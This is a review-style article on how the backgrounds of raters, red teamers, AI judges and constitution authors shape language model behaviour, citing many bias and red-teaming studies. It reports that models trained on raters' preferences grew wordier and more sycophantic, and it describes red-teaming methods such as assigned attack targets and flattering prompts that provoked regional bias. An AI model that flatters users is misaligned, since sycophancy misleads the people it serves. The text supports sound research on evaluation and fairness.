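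Men were less likely than women to find an answer toxic. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to find an answer emotionally aware, and Black raters were more likely to do so than white raters. The published figures make these differences sound larger than they are. Ali and colleagues report that Black raters' scores for emotional awareness were 44 percent higher than white raters', but this is a difference in odds, the probability that a rater agrees divided by the probability that the rater doesn't. If half of white raters agreed that an answer was emotionally aware, their odds would be 1 and Black raters' odds would be 1.44, which means that about 59 percent of Black raters would agree. By the same calculation, if 50 percent of liberals agreed, 56 percent of conservatives would, and if 50 percent of women found an answer toxic, 45 percent of men would.

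These results only partly fit the idea of salience. The prompts were about gender, and raters' sex affected their judgements of toxicity and stereotyping, while their race and politics did not. But Black and white raters differed more over how sensitive the answers were than women and men did over any of the five qualities, even though the prompts had not been chosen to relate to race.

Other studies have found differences between other groups of raters. In *Whose Preferences?* (2024), Lerner, Ash and colleagues showed 1,000 people pairs of similar comments, many of them toxic, that mentioned different groups, and asked whether it would be unfair to delete one and keep the other. Opinions differed by age, education and politics, but not detectably by sex or race. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compared how people ranked whole models. A model's rank within an age group differed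 from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Ranks can exaggerate differences, since a model with close rivals may drop three places after a tiny change in its score. In Ali and colleagues' data, however, age affected ratings of only one of the five qualities, helpfulness, so the trait that divides raters seems to depend heavily on what they are rating.

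### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then made copies of seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and trained each copy on ratings from a single group. They compared women with men, liberals with conservatives, and white raters with Black raters, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison.

Their method was direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training that needs no separate scoring program. It uses the same formula for the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another, but defines an answer's score as

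s = log (probability of the answer after training / probability before training)

Training raises the score of the answer raters preferred relative to the other, so the model becomes more likely to write answers like the preferred one.

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored each of the trained models' answers for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as yes or no. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black raters' ratings. Each difference amounts to about five more emotionally aware answers in every hundred. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on a group's ratings of one quality had no significant effect on the other.

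Technical decisions mattered more. The figures below are all for toxicity, so they can be compared directly:

| Choice | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings rather than men's | −0.035 |
| A five-point scale rather than a two-point one | −0.044 |
| Every rating rather than a majority vote | −0.084 |
| Direct preference optimisation rather than a rival training method | −0.139 |

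The comparison between women and men is also more extreme than any choice a company is likely to face, because one pool is all women and the other is all men. If the effect is proportional, raising women's share of the pool from 40 to 60 percent would lower the toxicity score by 0.007. Dropping the majority vote would lower it by twelve times as much.

The group effects are less certain than their small p-values make them seem. Ali and colleagues calculated those values by pooling results from seven models that had all learned from the same people. The p-value of 0.001 for the comparison between white and Black raters is therefore good evidence that an eighth model would show a similar difference, but much weaker evidence that a different set of Black raters would produce one. There were only 138 Black raters, who gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Each person also saw five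 answers picked at random, so the two groups partly rated different answers, and that alone could make the resulting models differ.

Ali and colleagues measured how toxic or emotionally aware the models were in general. They did not run paired-prompt tests, so their results don't show whether the model trained on men's ratings treated female users differently from male users.

### Generous raters and lower scores

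Black and conservative raters saw more emotional awareness in the answers than white and liberal raters did, yet the models trained on Black and conservative raters' ratings showed less of it.

Strictness may explain this. Women rated toxicity more strictly than men, and their ratings produced less toxic models. White and liberal raters were stricter about emotional awareness, and their ratings produced more emotionally aware models. In all three comparisons, the stricter group's models scored better. A rater who gives full marks to "I'm sorry to hear that" rewards a model for stopping there, while a stricter rater saves full marks for an answer that deals with what the user is upset about. However, direct preference optimisation learns from which answer is rated higher, and a rater who is generous to both answers can still prefer the same one. Generosity could matter if it leads to more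 ties at the top of the scale, because ties give the model no preference to learn from.

Alternatively, the scorer may be at fault. If GPT-4o mini scores emotional awareness more as white liberals would than as other groups would, models trained on white liberals' ratings will get higher scores even if every model has learned its own raters' taste equally well. Ali and colleagues checked the scorer against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85 percent agreement. With 50 answers, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, and the check could not show whether the scorer favours one group's judgements.

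Some evidence on a related subject suggests that who writes an AI system's specification does change how it treats people. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs*, tested the same model on five collections of offensive or hateful text. In all five, its ratings were closer to those of white annotators than Black annotators.

It is less likely that Black raters' judgements were simply noisier. Ali and colleagues measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

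α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. For toxicity, it was 0.44 among Black raters and 0.35 among white raters, so the Black raters agreed with one another somewhat more. Ali and colleagues did not report alpha for emotional awareness, where the pattern may be different.

Researchers could test these explanations by asking Black and white people to rate the finished models. If Black raters preferred the model trained on Black raters' judgements, the scorer would be the more likely explanation. If both groups preferred the other model, strictness would be more likely.

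### Majority votes and lost information

When three people rate an answer differently, a company has to decide what to tell the model. Ali and colleagues tried five approaches, and measured how far each one lowered toxicity from the level of the untrained models:

| What the model learned from | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
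| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

There is a good argument in principle against majority voting, which removes a minority's preferences from the data entirely if the minority loses every vote. In the invented case of the police search, where a fifth of raters disagreed with the rest, a scoring program that received every rating gave the majority's answer only a limited lead. If the company takes a majority vote first, the program receives a unanimous preference, and the formula puts no limit on the lead.

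Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is useful information, and that a majority vote suppresses minority views and weakens training. But averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though an average also reduces three opinions to one number. If preserving minority views were the reason training improved, averaging should have done much worse.

The small number of raters may be a better explanation. With about three raters and five possible ratings, there is often no majority. If one person disagrees that an answer is toxic, another is neutral and a third strongly agrees, the researchers' rule picks one of the three ratings at random. That would explain why majority voting did barely better than a single rater. An average uses all three ratings, so more of the raters' errors cancel out.

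The methods also gave the models different amounts of data to learn from. Keeping every rating provided up to 5,475 judgements, while most of the other methods left one for each of the 1,761 answers. Requiring all raters to agree left only about 260, which is probably the main reason it worked so badly. A company with fifty raters for each answer would lose much less accuracy by taking a majority vote, but it would still discard the minority's ratings.

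Lerner and colleagues instead tried giving groups equal weight, by training a separate program on the judgements of each sex, race, age group and political group and letting the programs vote. For eight of the nine groups, the vote predicted people's answers significantly better than a single program trained on all the data. The improvement may have little to do with fairness to small groups, because averaging several programs usually improves accuracy, as it did for the engineers. Large groups benefited too. Accuracy rose from 60.6 to 64.0 percent for white Democratic women aged 38 and over, one of the largest groups in the data. If the vote had worked only by shifting weight from large groups to small ones, accuracy for these women should have fallen.

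How a company combines ratings probably matters more than how a court combines votes, because judges and jurors can influence how their colleagues vote, while raters usually work alone. A rater who notices something the others have missed can only record it in their own rating.

### Differences within groups

The alphas also show how little raters in the same group agreed with each other. Alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals, and 0.33 among conservatives. Women therefore disagreed with each other about an answer's toxicity roughly 62 percent as much as they would have by chance.

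Some of this variation comes from individual raters being inconsistent. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people both rated and ranked the same four conversations. The conversation they rated highest also came first in their ranking only 69 percent of the time.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of whether demographic traits predict ratings, in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five sets of ratings by 2,614 Americans, including safety ratings of chatbot conversations from a collection called DICES. They then trained a language model to predict how a particular person would rate a particular text. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, sex, race and education, or an identification number that linked all of that person's ratings.

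When the model had already seen other ratings by the same person, demographic traits improved its predictions a little, and the rater's identification number improved them much more. When the rater was new, the traits hardly helped. Orlikowski and colleagues explained this by separating raters with common combinations of traits from raters whose combination was unique. Nearly all the improvement from traits was in predictions for raters with unique combinations. If only one rater is an Asian man in his sixties with a graduate degree, that description identifies him, and the model can learn his habits without learning anything about Asian men.

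This finding is compatible with real differences between groups. Suppose 59 percent of Black raters and 51 percent of white raters consider an answer emotionally aware. Knowing a rater's race would not improve a guess about their rating, because the best guess is "yes" for both groups. Yet replacing a white pool with a Black one would raise the share of approving ratings by eight points. Training uses thousands of ratings, so it can pick up a difference that is useless for predicting individuals. Hiring two or three Black raters would not reliably have the same effect, because their personal habits would outweigh the average difference.

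Training a model on a group's ratings also doesn't guarantee that it will suit the group. Lerner and colleagues trained models on judgements by white and non-white raters and tested each model on both groups. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Program trained on | Accuracy for non-white raters | Accuracy for white raters |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white raters | 55.6% | 58.1% |
| White raters | 58.4% | 66.5% |

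The program trained on white raters predicted non-white raters' answers better than the program trained on non-white raters did. Lerner and colleagues suggest that the amount of data and the level of agreement within each group may have contributed. There was too little data on raters' own opinions, so these programs predicted what raters thought the average American would say. The white raters may simply have given a clearer picture of a view that everyone was trying to describe.

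### Tailoring a model to its raters

So far, models tailored to particular groups have pleased those groups only slightly more than general models have. This suggests that the groups don't want very different things from a model.

Kirk and colleagues had the best opportunity to test this. In 2023, 1,500 people in 75 countries rated models' answers for a dataset called PRISM. Two years later, 530 of them returned and talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The second was the same model after further training on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the third had also learned each person's own preferences. The fourth had no further training but received a written description of the person.

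On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the model trained on everybody's ratings 4.33 points above the ordinary one, and the personal model 5.78 points above it. Personal tailoring therefore added only 1.46 points, about a quarter of the personal model's gain. The model with the written description scored 3.61 points below the ordinary one, largely because it gave shorter answers.

A model tailored to women, or to Mexicans, might gain even less than a personal model because it fits each person less closely, although a group can supply thousands of ratings and each person had given only about 45. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) tested tailoring by country with the PRISM data and also found little benefit. Across seven countries, the best tailored scoring programs predicted people's preferences correctly 63.0 percent of the time, compared with 62.6 percent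 for a single global program.

These results concern what people like in a conversation, and much of that seems to be common to everyone. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people preferred longer, more specific and more flattering answers. The models trained on their ratings became wordier, more sycophantic and more likely to act like a friend. Changing who does the rating would probably do little about a fault like flattery if most raters reward it, just as averaging the engineers' programs could not remove an error they all shared.

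The small gains do not rule out larger differences on particular subjects. A person's satisfaction with a whole conversation is a rough measure, and few of these people probably asked what to do after a police search. Raters who nearly all agree about recipes and travel plans might still disagree about how to answer that question.

### Opinions on unrelated subjects

Raters might also influence a model's views on subjects they never discussed. For example, someone who rates conversations about hotel bookings may prefer a certain tone, and a model might associate that tone with the politics of people who use it.

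Researchers looked for this effect in a small exploratory experiment. They trained four copies of a half-billion-parameter model, each on about 600 comparisons from everyday PRISM conversations rated by people in the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico. They then gave the copies survey questions on religion, the environment and other social issues. No copy matched opinion in its raters' country significantly better than opinion elsewhere. The American and British copies differed slightly in style, with more colons in the American answers and more question marks in the British ones, but a program correctly identified which of the two had written an answer only 53 percent of the time.

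Finding no effect in such a small model, with so few ratings, is weak evidence about commercial models. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that preference labels can pass on an unrelated preference, such as a liking for cats or lions, with up to 30,000 training examples, fifty times as many as each of the four copies had. So preference labels could in principle pass on raters' politics, but nobody has shown that they do.

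### AI judges

Companies increasingly use AI models instead of human raters. Rating still requires judgments about what is rude or offensive, and a model's judgments may resemble some people's more than others'.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. The models judged how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite work emails were and how intimate tweets were, all on five-point scales. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the five ratings with how often each human group had chosen them. Their measure of similarity is

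similarity = 1 − D/4

where D is the average number of steps by which ratings would have to move for the two distributions to match. A perfect match scores 1. If the model puts everything at one end of the scale and the humans put everything at the other, D is 4 and the similarity is 0.

The models matched white, college-educated annotators best. Among models further trained to be assistants, similarity was on average 0.047 higher to white annotators than to Black annotators. That gap is equivalent to moving about a fifth of all ratings by one step. The models matched women and men equally well.

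Small groups make such comparisons difficult. If a text has five white annotators and one Black annotator, the white ratings will be spread more smoothly, and a model may match them better for that reason alone. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with equal numbers of annotators from each group, and the order of the groups stayed the same for the assistants.

Alipour and colleagues' results support the finding about race but suggest that race explains little. Race and sex together accounted for only about 1.5 percent of the variation in whether an AI model and an annotator gave the same rating. The figure rose to about 21 percent when the researchers added the text's difficulty, the annotator's strictness and how closely the annotator agreed with others in the same group. Part of that increase is built in, because they calculated strictness and agreement from the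 ratings they were trying to explain. The two studies are also not fully independent, since both used the same collection of Reddit comments.

The lean toward white annotators may not come from human raters. Occhipinti and colleagues also tested 11 of the models in their base form, before the training that turns them into assistants. The gap between white and Black annotators was 0.089 in the base models, nearly twice as large as in the assistants, although it shrank when the researchers equalised the numbers of annotators. Base models have had no preference training, so much of the lean probably comes from the text they were trained on. A more varied rater pool might reduce it, but a company that examined only its raters would probably miss much of the cause.

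Occhipinti and colleagues tried to reduce the gap by asking the models to answer as a member of a particular group, for example as a Black annotator. In base models, this improved the match with every group. In the assistants, which companies would use as judges, it improved the match with white annotators and men but worsened it with Black annotators, Asian annotators and women. The match worsened most for Black annotators judging offensiveness, by 0.074, which is more than the original gap.

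The assistants seem to have acted on stereotypes. Black annotators found the comments more offensive than average, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but asking for a Black annotator's view moved the assistants' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet asking for a woman's view raised the assistants' ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators found the emails less polite than average, but asking for an Asian annotator's view made the assistants rate them as more polite. Larger models were no better at matching the groups' ratings.

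Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, also found that the scoring programs used for preference training matched several demographic groups' opinions poorly and sometimes rewarded harmful stereotypes. Instructing the programs to take a group's view was not enough to correct these problems.

None of these tests gave the judge a detailed specification to apply. A judge has less discretion when checking whether an answer tells the man in handcuffs about the deadline for a complaint than when rating how polite an email is, so its judgments may be less biased toward anyone's taste. If so, more would depend on the people who decided to include the deadline in the specification.

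## Red teams from different groups

Raters score answers to prompts that somebody else picked, whereas red teamers also choose the prompts. A more varied red team may therefore try a wider range of prompts, and its members may recognise harm that others miss in the same answer. In the invented police case, one tester might think of changing the man's dialect, and another might object to a reply that colleagues considered balanced. Researchers know more about who recognises harm, because they can show everyone the same answers and count who objects.

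### Matching testers to the group under attack

The idea of matching testers to the people a model might harm comes from an experiment at Google DeepMind. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) recruited 313 people in the United States, who attacked a commercial model in 8,360 conversations and judged the results.

A computer generated separate instructions for each conversation. They specified which safety rule the attacker should try to break, how hard to push and what kind of use to imitate, but not the topic. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also specified a target group, defined by race, sex or both. Members of that group carried out half of the attacks on it.

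Two annotators then rated whether the model had broken the rule, choosing "definitely", "probably", "probably not" or "definitely not", and explained why. If their ratings were at least two steps apart, an arbiter read both explanations and gave a third rating. A split between "probably" and "probably not" did not go to an arbiter, even though those annotators disagreed about whether the model had broken the rule. The annotators and arbiter normally belonged to the group under attack, but the researchers gave some conversations to outside annotators for comparison.

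| | Members of the group | Other people | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators found hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Annotators found stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Annotators, both rules together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |
| Attackers broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attackers broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

Members of the group were clearly more likely to find hate speech, but not stereotypes. The overall gap is probably nearer four points than six, because a combined figure of 39 percent doesn't fit with 41 percent for each rule. (The text of *STAR* gives 30 percent, which its tables contradict.) Only 17 percent of these conversations had annotators of both kinds, so the comparison is mostly between different conversations.

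The annotators' explanations suggest that members and outsiders noticed different things. Members objected more often to indirect references and flattering stereotypes. Outsiders were more likely to excuse a model that had added a disclaimer, but also more likely to blame it for not challenging a user's offensive remark. Arbiters usually weighed both arguments instead of just picking a side. Arbitration therefore gives a lone annotator a chance to persuade somebody, which ordinary raters don't have, though Weidinger and colleagues did not test whether it gave better verdicts than a vote.

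Testers were not significantly more successful when their attacks targeted their own group. But the experiment was a poor test of whether they would look for different problems, because the instructions told everyone what to look for. A Black tester and a white tester who are both told to provoke stereotypes about Black women have little freedom to choose different ones.

The instructions seem to have had a large effect. Weidinger and colleagues sorted conversations by subject and compared them with two more open-ended exercises, one by Anthropic and one at a public contest in 2023. Racism, gender bias and hatred of particular groups accounted for 51 percent of the *STAR* sample, 15 percent of Anthropic's and 7 percent of the contest's. The exercises differed in other ways too, but a company can evidently get its testers to look for racial bias much more often by asking them to.

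### Recognising harm that others miss

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) studied recognition on a larger scale, using AI-generated images. For a dataset called DIVE, they recruited 637 people from 30 groups, such as young Black women and older Latino men, and asked them to rate 1,000 images together with the prompts that produced them. People from at least 20 of the groups rated each image.

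The researchers then simulated the small panels that companies often use. They drew five ratings of an image from one group and five from everyone else, and noted whether one panel flagged it and the other passed it. They repeated this 100 times and counted the images on which the panels disagreed at least half the time. In the bias category, South Asian, Latino and Black panels each caught 24 to 28 images that the other panels passed, or 5 to 6 percent of the category's 450 images. In each category, women caught 9 to 14 images that men passed. The shares would probably be smaller for ordinary images, because Rastogi and colleagues had favoured images that divided earlier raters.

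Those earlier raters had training in safety policy, and they passed many images in the bias category that the 637 people considered harmful. Rastogi and colleagues didn't know the policy raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't tell whether background or training explained the difference. They also asked the 637 people about harm to themselves and harm to others, and used the higher score, which makes the policy raters look more lenient.

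A group may catch more because it is stricter or because it knows something. A company can imitate strictness by flagging images at a lower score, but it can't acquire knowledge that way. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) examined this with the same ratings in *Just a strange pic*. Everyone tended to see less harm to themselves than to others, but the gap was 0.36 points for men and 0.22 for women on a scale from 0 to 4. If women were reacting to how the images showed women, removing the 350 sexual or gender-related images should have reduced this contrast between the sexes, but it hardly changed. Removing the images about race and nationality also had little effect on the contrast between white and other raters.

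The *STAR* results leave a similar doubt because they combine all the groups. If women in the study were stricter than men about attacks on women but not about attacks on men, that would be better evidence of special knowledge.

Members of a group are sometimes less strict than outsiders in judging harm. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected six ratings for each of 6,822 social media posts about groups such as Muslims, Jews and women, three from members of the group and three from outsiders. The two sides disagreed on 27.5 percent of the posts, usually because outsiders saw harm where members saw none. For posts about Asian people, however, outsiders more often missed harm. Adding members of a group to a red team may therefore remove false alarms as well as reveal new failures. False alarms can do harm, since an oversensitive filter may block harmless posts by the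 people it should protect.

Recruiting people with direct experience of a subject may not be enough to change the results. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked 104 people to rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Half had direct experience of the subject, such as having migrated. Those participants found the posts more relevant to themselves, but their ratings of harm did not differ significantly from the other participants' ratings (p = 0.61).

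Munir and colleagues also had some participants first talk to a chatbot about their own experience. The chatbot wrote a summary that they kept beside them. These participants gave an average harm rating of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for those who did not have the conversation. The effect was larger among people without direct experience. Participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted, but their ratings also became more varied, which would be odd if they were all trying to give the same expected answer. With only 104 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of recruitment.

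### Searching in different places

The clearest difference in how red teams search comes from language. In 2025, IMDA, the Singapore government's agency for digital technology and media, published the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*. It describes a contest in which 54 experts from nine Asian countries tested four models. The experts first agreed on the main kinds of bias in each country, which included caste in India and people's home region in South Korea. They then posed as ordinary users and reported 2,209 failures, of which annotators accepted 1,335. Most failures took a single message to produce. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked particularly well.

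Of the accepted failures, 69 percent were in regional languages and the rest in English. That split doesn't measure how much worse the models were in regional languages, because some testers were more fluent in them. But a team that spoke only English would not have found the failures in Thai or Vietnamese. Translating English tests would help only partly. *Anecdoctoring* (2025) points out that false claims vary by culture as well as by language, so translated prompts miss the ones that circulate locally.

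Testers who share a language can also search differently. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked 20 people from South Korean universities outside Seoul to provoke models into treating graduates of such universities as inferior. The participants used their own experiences of discrimination to decide what to try. They reported stress and negative thoughts about their group, but also felt that they were protecting it. The study had no comparison group from universities in Seoul, so it can't show that the participants found anything others would have missed. The Singapore contest has the same weakness.

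Professional teams may lack this kind of knowledge. None of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most testers employed by companies have limited knowledge of language, culture, history and law.

A team can widen its search somewhat without hiring anyone. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes a tool that rewrites test prompts from the viewpoint of invented people, and reports that it led testers to approaches they would not have thought of themselves. The tool relies on an AI model's idea of those people, which is a risk because models asked to rate texts as a member of a particular group often fell back on stereotypes.

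### Estimating how many failures remain

Comparing two testers' lists also makes it possible to estimate how many failures both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting how many marked fish are in the next catch. Software engineers borrowed the method to estimate how many defects an inspection had missed, and *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies it to AI agents.

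Suppose one tester finds 50 failures and another finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. The second tester found 20 of the first tester's 50, or 40 percent. If she found 40 percent of all the failures, her 40 imply a total of 100. In general,

estimated total = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (50 × 40) / 20 = 100

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of failures on both. Together the testers have found 50 + 40 − 20 = 70 failures, so about 30 remain unseen.

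This works only if the second tester is no more likely to find a failure because the first one did. Suppose the model actually has 200 failures, of which 100 appear only in Thai, and neither tester speaks Thai. Their lists could be exactly the same as before, and the estimate would still be 100, but 130 failures would remain instead of 30. More precisely,

estimated total = true total × (p₁ × p₂) / p₁₂

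where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of all failures that each tester finds, and p₁₂ is the share that both find. If the testers search independently, p₁₂ equals p₁ × p₂ and the estimate is right on average, or nearly so. Here p₁ is 0.25, p₂ is 0.20 and p₁₂ is 0.10, twice what independence would give, so the estimate is half the true total. Testers with similar backgrounds are likely to have this problem, much as engineers of the same sex wrote programs that made similar mistakes. It also arises if some failures are simply easier to find.

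The table shows how much depends on the overlap when the lists still contain 50 and 40 failures:

| Failures on both lists | Found in all | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 67 | 7 |
| 20 | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| 5 | 85 | 400 | 315 |

Two testers who think alike may therefore conclude that they have nearly finished when they have merely looked in the same places.

With a varied team, the estimate can be too high instead. If the testers divide the work between them, their lists will overlap little even if few failures remain to be found. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a similar problem with two ways of finding citations, by label and by name. Authors need only one of the two, so few citations appeared on both lists and the estimated total was too high. Differences in what testers recognize as harmful have the same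 effect, since a tester may provoke a harmful answer, consider it harmless and leave it off her list. A company could avoid that by saving every conversation and having the same annotators judge them all.

### From a finding to a changed model

A tester's finding changes the released model only if the company acts on it and nobody else would have found the same failure in time. In the first example, the second tester added 20 failures to the list, not 40. Few public studies track whether such findings change a model. Weidinger and colleagues stopped at the annotations, and Rastogi and colleagues did not retrain an image model. IMDA planned to turn the Singapore findings into automated tests, but the next contest, in 2026, focused on leaks of private data.

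Companies describe some of the later steps in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it fixes weaknesses found by internal and external testers and checks new models against attacks that worked before. It also reports that the model responds more safely than its predecessor to difficult requests, some of which came from human red teamers, so testers' findings do reach released models.

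The cards are less informative about whether testers' backgrounds matter. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 mentions "expert humans and external testers", a phrase that describes the testers' skills and employers. It also reports over 700,000 hours of processor time spent on automated attacks, which may find some of the same failures as people. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on crowd workers and external testing, and another Anthropic card covers political even-handedness and a standard test for stereotypes. To judge the effect of a varied team, outsiders would need to know which testers found which failures and which of those failures the company fixed.

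The closest experiment is about a filter for toxic posts. Suvarna and colleagues trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on labels from different people, then tested them on 669 new posts. Members of the groups decided the right answers.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' | 72.3% |
| Majority of members and outsiders | 74.9% |
| Members' | 75.2% |

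Training on outsiders' labels produced most of the improvement. Switching to members' labels added 2.9 points, or about 19 posts, and members' labels beat those from a mixed pool by only about two posts. The test also favoured the filter trained on members' labels, because members had set the standard.

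## Public input into the rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand members of the public what rules their models should follow. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own rules. This experiment is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a specification's authors affect how a model treats people. OpenAI compared the public's views with its Model Spec and changed some of the spec's wording, but did not train a model to measure the effect.

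### A constitution by a thousand Americans

Anthropic ran its experiment in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, sex, income and region, but they could not balance the sample by race with the survey company's tools. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because others had submitted a lot of nonsense in the pilot studies.

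Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Each person had to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements before adding one. The researchers started with 21 example statements, and participants added 1,127. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything a constitution could not make the model do, such as report crimes, which left 275 statements.

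To choose among these, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and gave each statement the score

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The researchers took statements from the top of the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score among these statements was 0.723, which requires the support of about 85 percent of each group. A statement supported by everyone in one group and half of the other would score 0.5, however large the first group was.

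*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, calls this a kind of majority rule. No minority can get a rule adopted on its own, but the test is stricter than majority rule because either group can block a statement that most participants support. However, it protects only groups that show up in the voting patterns. If a minority makes up 12 percent of each group, and all of its members reject a statement that everyone else accepts, the score is 0.88 × 0.88, or 0.77, and the statement becomes a rule.

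The method also removed most of the controversial ideas. Participants rejected a statement that AI should put the common good above individual rights, and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had labelled eight of their own 21 examples as potentially controversial, and only the one about conspiracy theories has a clear counterpart in the final text. The examples about marginalised communities, historical injustice and free speech do not appear there. Different authors would be most likely to change the rules on subjects like these, so the experiment mainly tested the effect of authorship on subjects where authors agree. On half of the 275 statements, the shares of votes to agree and to disagree differed by at least 75 percentage points.

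### Two texts that were half alike

The researchers merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The public constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's.

About half of the concepts appeared in both Anthropic's constitution and the public one. Some of that overlap may come from the researchers, who had based seven of their examples on Anthropic's constitution. Six of those seven have counterparts in the public constitution. Participants had to approve these ideas for them to be included, but they might not have thought of them on their own.

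The public text put more emphasis on objectivity than Anthropic's did, and more often described what the model should do rather than what it should avoid. It included a principle about being accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's lacked, but had no equivalent of Anthropic's four principles against offending people from non-Western or less wealthy backgrounds. The researchers had included respect for non-Western perspectives among their examples, but it did not make the final text, perhaps because every participant lived in the United States.

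Neither text mentioned complaints against the police, but both would affect the answer to the man who had been kept in handcuffs. Anthropic's text included a principle that the model should avoid giving specific legal advice and suggest a lawyer. The public text had no such principle, so a model following it might more readily explain how to file a complaint. But it also favoured answers that reflect "all sides of a situation", which might lead the model to defend the officer.

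### Two models trained alike

Anthropic used a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model applies the constitution to rate responses for harmlessness, replacing human raters. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution, keeping the earlier training data, prompts, settings and human ratings of helpfulness the same.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
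| Test of knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Human ratings of helpfulness | 6 | 8 |
| Human ratings of harmlessness | 0 | 22 |

The two models were about equally capable. The ratings are on the Elo scale, which is best known from chess. On that scale, a lead of 22 points means that raters would prefer the model trained on Anthropic's constitution with probability

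1 / (1 + 10^(−22/400)) ≈ 0.53

or about 53 times in a hundred. Huang and colleagues say this difference only just reached statistical significance. (They label the score "harmfulness" in one place, which would reverse its meaning, but their discussion treats a higher score as better.) An earlier blog post, Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, reported no significant difference in either rating.

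The main difference was in social bias. The researchers used a test called BBQ, whose questions leave out the information needed to answer them. An invented example is "A tall man and a short man applied for a job. Who was bad at it?" The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that keeps choosing the short man is relying on a stereotype. The model trained on the public constitution was less biased in all nine categories: age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race, religion, sexual orientation and social class. Anthropic called the difference "clear but small".

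The largest improvements were for disability and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle about accessibility may explain the improvement for disability, but the public constitution doesn't mention physical appearance. The model also improved on nationality, even though the public constitution, unlike Anthropic's, had no principles about non-Western people.

A more general change in the model could explain all nine results. The public constitution favoured answers that give information only when the model is highly confident in it. A model that learned this might say "I can't tell" more often, which would lower its bias score in every category. This would still be a real improvement, because the model would make fewer unfounded assumptions about people. But it would come from a rule about evidence, which a company could add without changing who writes its constitution.

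BBQ measures what a model assumes about people in a story. It doesn't show whether either model would have treated a disabled user differently from anyone else.

### Political opinions and individual answers

Huang and colleagues also gave the models questions from American opinion surveys. Both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives, and changing the constitution did not measurably change that lean. However, the model trained on the public constitution matched every political group's answers less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points. The researchers think this was because it more often declined to give an opinion, apparently because the fairly representative group of Americans who contributed to its constitution wanted it to be impartial.

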